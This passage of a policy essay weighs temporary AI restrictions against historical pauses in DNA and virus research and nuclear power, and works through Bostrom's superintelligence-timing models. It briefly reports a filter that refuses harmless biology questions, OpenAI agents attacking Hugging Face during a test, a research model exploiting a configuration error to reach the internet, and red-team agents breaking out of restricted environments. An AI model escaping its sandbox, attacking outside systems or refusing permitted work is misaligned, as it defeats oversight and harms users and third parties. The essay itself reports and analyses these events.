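On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day, with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

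Fable 5 was also more restricted than before. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that Fable 5 also refused basic biology questions, although it had blocked some questions about biological research from the start.

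The dates are therefore well documented, but nobody has measured the harm. Anthropic gave no figures for lost revenue or lost work. The Independent reported the signatories' warnings but gave no count of flaws that went unrepaired or attacks that succeeded because of the order. The signatories' claim is plausible, and Hugging Face's trouble with filters a month later shows how such a loss could happen.

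The new filter could eventually do more harm than the suspension. Suppose its false alarms remove a tenth of Fable 5's value to users. After 190 days, users will have lost as much as they did in the 19 days without the model. If the false alarms remove only a hundredth, reaching the same loss would take more than five years, and people will have moved on to other models long before then.

Stamos's worry about precedent has some support. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first. That restriction was short too, and OpenAI released the models more widely in July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement between Anthropic and the administration a "fragile truce".

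### GPT-2 and two pauses in biology

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 ended with full publication. In February the company published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, had built and published a model of the same size using about $50,000 worth of computing, so withholding the full model for another year would have achieved very little.

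Biologists paused some of their own work in July 1974. They had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as adding genes for antibiotic resistance to bacteria that didn't have them. In the letter, they also called for an international meeting early the next year. At that meeting, in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, the scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them a few years later, when the danger looked smaller than people had feared.

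Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with helping to keep research from outpacing understanding of its risks, but notes that commercial rivals rarely hold back as scientific ones sometimes do. The scientists who asked for the pause in 1974 were delaying their own work too, so they had a strong reason to keep it short. Politicians could also be fairly quick to lift restrictions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of DNA research at Harvard and MIT for three months. It extended the halt once, took advice from a panel of residents, and let the work go ahead in early 1977.

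Research on dangerous viruses took longer to resume. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It set no end date and promised to decide on a policy after a public review. The advisory board reported in May 2016, but the government didn't lift the pause until December 2017, 38 months after it began.

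The pause was only partial. The New York Times' *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* (McNeil, 2017) reported that the pause stopped 21 projects at first and that NIH later exempted ten of them. When the pause ended, officials began reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one. Restrictions returned in May 2025, when President Trump suspended funding for what he called dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

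### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium that took Germany's seven oldest reactors offline. None had restarted by that summer, when parliament permanently closed all seven, along with an eighth that was already out of service, and set dates for closing the rest. The last three shut down in April 2023.

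This is the clearest case of what Bostrom fears, but the moratorium may not have been the main cause. In 2002 Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident. She was returning to a policy that already had wide support.

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. Operators shut down the surviving ones as they came due for inspection and couldn't get permission to restart them. Two ran from the summer of 2012 until September 2013, and no others restarted until August 2015. By the end of 2024, 14 were back in operation and 21 had closed permanently, including all six at the damaged plant.

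Several bodies could keep a Japanese reactor shut. A new regulator wrote stricter standards and had to check each reactor against them. By custom, utilities also sought the local governor's consent. A court could still intervene after that. In 2016, one ordered two reactors at the Takahama plant to stay offline weeks after the utility had begun restarting them. A higher court reversed the order a year later.

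*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimates that higher electricity prices after the closures led to about 1,280 extra deaths during very cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Because the increases varied from place to place, the economists could estimate how much less electricity people used when it became more expensive, and how many more people died in very cold weather.

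Those cities had 28% of the population. If people elsewhere died at the same rate, the national total would be about 4,600, though other places have different winters and had different price increases. The estimate leaves out any deaths from smoke from burning the extra coal, oil and gas.

Neidell and colleagues point out that 1,280 deaths is more than the 1,232 that earlier research attributed to the evacuation around the plant. But closing the other reactors couldn't save people from an accident that had already happened, so this comparison doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake. The deaths from expensive electricity should be weighed against the deaths another accident might have caused, multiplied by the probability of that accident. Some reactors also needed safety work that would have kept them offline for a while anyway.

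The delay led to the deaths in cold weather, and the permanent closure of reactors that could have run safely is a lasting loss.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares the company's latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

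The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown security flaws, which OpenAI repaired. It also barred its training systems from the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, the company said in a 23 October statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

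Eleven days was long enough for OpenAI to learn something useful. It had a specific problem and people working on it, so the share of dangers it could expect to catch (q in the earlier arithmetic) was well above zero. But it decided for itself when it had done enough. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

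In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) admires the August pause but doubts that a company can keep pausing like this while its competitors keep going. She says that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that the company released it anyway. If she is right, the pause ended before anyone had established that the model was safe.

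### What the short restrictions had in common

| Restriction | Planned length | Actual length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Open-ended, in stages | 9 months | Full publication |
| Some DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Until a planned meeting | 7 months | Most work resumed under safety rules |
| Bird-flu experiments, 2012–13 | 60 days | 1 year | Work resumed in some countries |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Until a policy review | 38 months | Case-by-case review |
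| Germany's oldest reactors, 2011 | 3 months | Permanent | Closure of all reactors by 2023 |
| Japan's reactors, from 2011 | None set | Over 4 years for most of those that restarted | 14 running by the end of 2024 |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | None announced | 18 days | Return with stricter filters |
| OpenAI training, August 2026 | None announced | About 2 weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Training resumed |
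| OpenAI training, September 2026 | None announced | 11 days | Training resumed with tighter security |

In most of the cases that ended within a year, the people hurt by the restriction could lift it themselves. OpenAI was losing training time, and Berg's colleagues were losing experiments. Anthropic couldn't lift the order on Fable 5, but it was in direct talks with the government, which could, and millions of its customers had just lost a product they were using. A company whose model the government never allowed onto the market would have no customers to complain about losing it.

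Having a definite task also helped restrictions end. Anthropic had to block one technique, OpenAI had to secure its training systems, and the biologists had to hold a meeting. Japanese utilities had to satisfy a regulator, a governor and sometimes a judge, any of whom could say no. A rule that keeps a model closed "until it is safe" would be more like the Japanese case, because people could go on disagreeing about what counts as safe.

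Setting an end date seems less reliable. It should help, because a restriction then lapses unless officials act to continue it, and a company can be held to a date it has promised publicly, as DeepMind was with its code for AlphaFold 3. But the flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, and Germany's three-month restriction became permanent.

Things also rarely went back to how they were before a restriction. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments expand their powers in an emergency and give up only some of the new powers afterwards. Similarly, some new rules stayed in place after the restrictions on DNA research, virus research and Fable 5 ended, though keeping them may be right if people have learned something about the danger. GPT-2 is the exception, because nobody can attach new conditions to weights that people have already downloaded.

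Nine cases can't establish how often temporary restrictions become permanent. Even if they were a random sample and all nine had ended, the true share that become permanent could be as high as 28%, because at that rate all nine would still end about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). That is well above the 11% that would cancel the advantage of waiting in the publication example. The sample is also far from random. People remember these cases because they were controversial, three come from the AI industry in a single summer, and a forgotten restriction that is still in force would not have been included.

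## Weighing the losses of delay against a catastrophe

A permanent restriction on an AI model deprives people of that model, but they can still build another. Humanity could not recover from extinction, which some researchers think advanced AI could cause. Nick Bostrom has twice compared that loss with the losses of delay, and he reached different conclusions because he counted different people each time.

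### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) first estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each star, or 10²³ in all. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses about 10²³ potential lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

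Bostrom concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose people could use the stars for one billion years. Arriving 10 million years late would lose 1% of that time, and raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point would also lose 1% of it on average. By this estimate, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as a delay of 10 million years, which is far longer than any proposed delay to AI.

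The delay is an enormous cost of waiting, but extinction is a lasting loss of everything that would have come later. (The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now mostly use the phrase for the second loss, although Bostrom's title refers to the first.)

This argument assumes an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, so a happy life that never begins is a loss. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose matter, so extinction is bad mainly because it cuts short the lives of people already here. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that loss at about 40 years for each of six billion people, a huge disaster, but in the same range as world poverty or disease.

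He allowed that if new technology could let people alive today live for a very long time, someone with a person-affecting view would also have a strong reason to want it soon. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe.

### The 97% threshold

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom quantifies the tradeoff between delay and catastrophe. He counts only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which corresponds to roughly 1,400 more years of life on average.

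Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now (putting it into general use) and never launching it, and let x be the chance that a launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives people more years on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for instance because nobody learned to stop ageing, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If it added a single year, the threshold would be 2.4%. Bostrom also allows for life getting better. If each year after the launch is worth two of today's, the 33.3% threshold rises to 66.7%.

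On the calculation's assumptions, people can expect to live longer with a launch than without one if the risk is below 97%. Bostrom heads his table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", which invites readers to take 97% as the risk he thinks people should accept, but he writes that his results don't on their own support any particular policy. The threshold is this high only because the calculation compares launching with never launching. If people can wait for AI to become safer, they should often hold out for a much lower risk.

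### Waiting for the risk to fall

Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m1 the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let p be the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and suppose that safety work reduces p at a rate of k a year. Someone deciding whether to wait slightly longer faces two gains and a loss, here given per year of waiting:

- They gain a year of ordinary life.
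- They gain kp × 1,400 years on average, because the launch becomes safer.
- They lose m0 × (1 − p) × 1,400 years on average, because they may die before the launch.

The gains and the loss are equal when

m1 + kp = m0(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1)/(k + m0)

If the risk is already below this level, people should launch at once. With k = 0.5, the level is 0.0243/0.525, or about 4.6%. A risk that starts at 20% takes about 2.9 years to fall that far.

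In this example, launching at once gives people 1,120 more years on average, and waiting 2.9 years gives them 1,244. Waiting ten years cuts the risk to about 0.1%, but 22% of people die before the launch, so the average drops to 1,098.

Bostrom uses the same rule in Appendix A but states safety progress as the percentage by which risk falls each year, so a k of 0.5 is a fall of 39% a year. The table shows the best waiting time he finds for each of several rates, along with the risk at launch calculated from his formula.

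| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 20% or 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

(One of his published figures looks wrong. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, his table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

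Fast progress on safety shortens the best wait before launch because the work is soon done. Slow progress can shorten it too, because people would die waiting for very little extra safety. With progress of 10% a year, for example, the best plan is to launch while the chance of killing everyone is still nearly one in five.

The assumed death rate also makes short waits look worse than they are. A constant 2.5% a year gives an average of 40 more years of life, but real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply with age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. At that lower rate, the best wait in the example with k = 0.5 grows from 2.9 years to roughly five.

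### Discounting and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. He first applies a discount rate of 3%, so that people care less about later years. This removes much of the value of living for centuries and so favours waiting. Next he supposes that life after a launch is twice as good as life now. People who discount the future want that better life sooner, which favours launching.

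Bostrom's third addition is risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it, even though the average remaining life is the same. He uses a curve from health economics in which x years are worth x^0.74, so each extra year counts for a little less than the one before. This degree of risk aversion is fairly mild, and on its own it would lower the 97% threshold only to about 93%.

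| Version of the model | Risk starts at 20%, falls 50% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.6 years | Launch now |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 29.1 years |
| Also with life twice as good | 1.9 years | Launch now |
| Also with risk aversion | 2.3 years | 4.4 years |

The choice of version hardly matters when safety progress is fast, but when progress is slow, the best delay can be anywhere from zero to 29 years, depending on assumptions about which reasonable people could disagree. Nobody has measured the initial risk of extinction or how fast safety work reduces it.

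### Tests and the short pause

People could use test results to decide when to release the system instead of choosing a date in advance. In Bostrom's model of this approach, the system's starting risk of killing everyone is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk therefore passes four times out of five, so researchers learn little from a single pass.

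Even these weak tests help. In one scenario, people with tests wait 5.1 years on average instead of 3.9, and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety work goes faster in later years, they wait 4.2 years instead of 6.3 and accept slightly more risk. They do better in both scenarios because they can launch early if the system passes and hold back if it fails. But the tests are useless if the decision-maker has already settled on a launch date.

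Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is just after someone has built a system capable of superintelligence and before it enters general use. Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have the more capable system, they can probe it, fix it and use it to help with the research.

In one scenario, he assumes that the risk then falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. A risk of 20% would drop to about 14% in those first months and 10.5% after 1.3 years. Another five years would only bring it down to 8%. With these numbers, the best pause is 1.3 years.

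In Bostrom's model, speeding up development can even be the better choice when the capability would normally arrive in five years. If the starting risk is 20% and safety work goes slowly in the meantime, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system at once if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

The rates are assumptions, though people plausibly learn more from the real system, as OpenAI did during its 11-day pause in September. The larger problem is the model's assumption that a system is harmless until launch, yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an internal test. If a more capable system could do serious damage from inside a laboratory, building it sooner would bring forward both the danger and the safety research.

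Bostrom considers the danger that weaker AI might make the world more violent during the pause. If the death rate doubled, the best pause in the 20% case would shrink from 1.3 years to about seven months. He also lists ways a pause could backfire besides becoming permanent. People might pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI jumps ahead when it ends. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes.

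### People who don't exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed that the philosopher Bostrom, who had done so much to put future generations on the agenda, has now left them out. He acknowledges that Bostrom says so openly and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. But he thinks a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, particularly if politicians might take it as a guide.

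Bostrom replied to a similar complaint below the online version, writing that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or endorse it all things considered. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can work out what each part implies before combining them.

That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the missing part could change the answer a great deal. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the risk of launching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people) with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. If humanity's survival is all that matters, the death of an individual doesn't count against waiting. With the same falling risk as before, people should launch when

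p = h/(k + h)

where h is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as a nuclear war. If h is 0.1% and k is 0.5, that means waiting 9.2 years, until the risk is 0.2%.

So even the impersonal view doesn't always favour a very long delay, because the world isn't safe in the meantime. If safety work were ten times slower, a launch would be acceptable under the same formula at a risk of about 2%. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warned that people who care only about their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

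Someone who cares about both themselves and humanity falls in between. If they value humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of their own life, and we leave out the other causes of extinction, their best wait in the example is about 4.4 years. For someone who cares only about people now alive, it is 2.9 years.

### How much longer would people live?

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or let people live on as computer programs. That assumes a lot, given that AI's measured benefits for patients have so far been modest. If people lived 60 more years instead of 1,400, the best time to launch in the same example would be after 5.1 years, at a risk of 1.6%.

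He also argues that AI just short of superintelligence is unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need trials and then have to reach the whole world. Superintelligence might face some of the same obstacles, but in his model death rates fall on the day it launches. If the new medicine took ten years to arrive, the 97.1% threshold would fall only to 96.4%, because people who survived those ten years would still gain so much.

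Other medical progress could matter more. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for AI to become very safe might make sense. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. If it is fairly likely, his main figures overstate the losses from waiting.

### Who agreed to the operation?

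Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. The comparison is fair in one respect, since refusing the operation doesn't make the patient safe, but surgeons ask for the patient's consent first. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention this in his paper. He suspects most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000.

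When another reader raised the surgery problem, Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. He is right, and a patient would want to see such an analysis. But it doesn't settle the hard question of how to decide when there are eight billion patients with different interests.

Under Bostrom's formula, the best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live. With k = 0.5 and a starting risk of 20%, someone with ten years left should want a launch in about four and a half months, at a risk of 16.5%, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait 3.7 years, until the risk is 3.1%. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain. However, a healthy young person would then face a much greater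 risk of death for other people's benefit.

The averages also don't show who dies. Bostrom notes that x could instead stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill. Under the simple formula, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would then be worthwhile if the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. Bostrom's simplest model leaves out how the gains and losses are shared, and no choice of discount rate can correct for that.

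People also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers old people who want AI delayed for their grandchildren's sake and young people who want its help soon for their parents, and thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only people alive today. Many of them want humanity to continue whether or not they live to see it, so a calculation meant to serve their interests should include that wish.

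### Gambling for income

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should use AI that raises its growth but has a constant yearly risk of causing extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as people value a 10% rise in income more than 1% of their remaining lives. That holds until they value a year of life at ten times a year's income. If they value it at six times a year's income today, another year of AI is worth the risk.

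If every doubling of income is worth the same to them, they will reach that point after 40 years, when incomes are 55 times as high as today. The total chance of extinction over those years is 33%. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4%.

Rich people therefore have little reason to risk their lives for more income. They have more reason to accept the risk if AI also reduces death rates, and in Jones's model this greatly increases the risk a society should tolerate. Jones's cautious cases and Bostrom's 97% differ mostly on whether AI will raise incomes or extend lives.

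### What an extra year would have to achieve

Häggström worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead. In September 2026, however, Amodei argued for taking an extra year or two. His argument depended on researchers using the time well.

Bostrom's basic model gives a rough estimate of how much safety work must reduce the risk to justify a delay. If the risk is 20%, a one-year delay benefits people now alive if safety work lowers the risk to about 18%. A two-year delay must lower it to about 16%. These figures assume a yearly death rate of 2.5%. At the actual rate of 0.75%, a one-year delay need only lower the risk to 19.5%. On the impersonal view, with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, a reduction of even a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

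A one-year delay is harder to justify if the risk is small. If the risk starts at 1%, the delay isn't worthwhile on Bostrom's figures, even if it removes the risk entirely. With the lower death rate, it would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk to about a third of a percent or less. People who disagree with Amodei about a year's delay may therefore care just as much about the lives at stake and disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is.

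Amodei wants the extra time before AI reaches the critical level, while Bostrom would put it later because he expects researchers to achieve more once they have the real system. Amodei's timing has an advantage if developers can't contain such a system, and Bostrom's does if the work on weaker systems turns out not to apply. People could do some of each, although a society that has just waited two years may be reluctant to wait again.

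### From superintelligence to one model's weights

Deciding whether to publish one model's weights is a much smaller choice than deciding whether to delay AI as a whole. Campaigners sometimes count the 170,000 people who die each day as losses from delaying AI. But a company that withholds one set of weights may not delay AI at all, since it can still use the model and train the next one. Publishing the weights could also help less careful competitors catch up, so that superintelligence arrives sooner but with less safety work done.

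The benefits of publishing are also far smaller than 1,400 years per person. In the earlier hospital example, a six-month delay with a pass-through of a quarter led to 12,500 deaths, or about one in 650,000 of the people now alive. If publishing the weights raised the chance of human extinction by more than one in 650,000, it would cause more deaths on average than the delay, even without counting future generations.

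That does not settle the matter in favour of withholding, because nobody can tell whether publishing a particular model raises the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, one in ten million or not at all. Publishing it might even lower the chance, for example if outside researchers found a dangerous flaw that also affects later models. A critic of withholding who takes the impersonal view should therefore base their case mainly on safety research and defence, because on that view the 12,500 deaths would hardly count.

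For most models, smaller disasters are a better basis for comparison. A 0.1% chance of an attack that kills ten million people amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, not far from the 12,500. The decision then depends on questions that both sides can collect evidence about, such as whether the attackers could use another model and how many of the patients would have got the treatment late anyway.

Companies also publish AI models repeatedly, whereas Bostrom's analysis covers a single launch. If each of 50 releases carried a separate 0.1% chance of such an attack, the chance of at least one would be about 5%. A risk that seems tolerable for one release can therefore be too high to accept for every release. The risks wouldn't simply add up, though, because 50 similar models would share many of the same dangers.

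Bostrom's reasons for a short pause apply fairly well to a finished AI system, because its developers can study the real system and probably find the most serious problems early. In his model, a delay without safety work has no benefit unless the system is so dangerous that nobody should ever launch it.

His argument for basing the decision on test results also applies here. A company could promise to publish a model's weights once the model has passed certain tests, and to withhold them if it fails. For that to work, the company would have to choose tests that a harmless model can pass and say beforehand who will judge the results.
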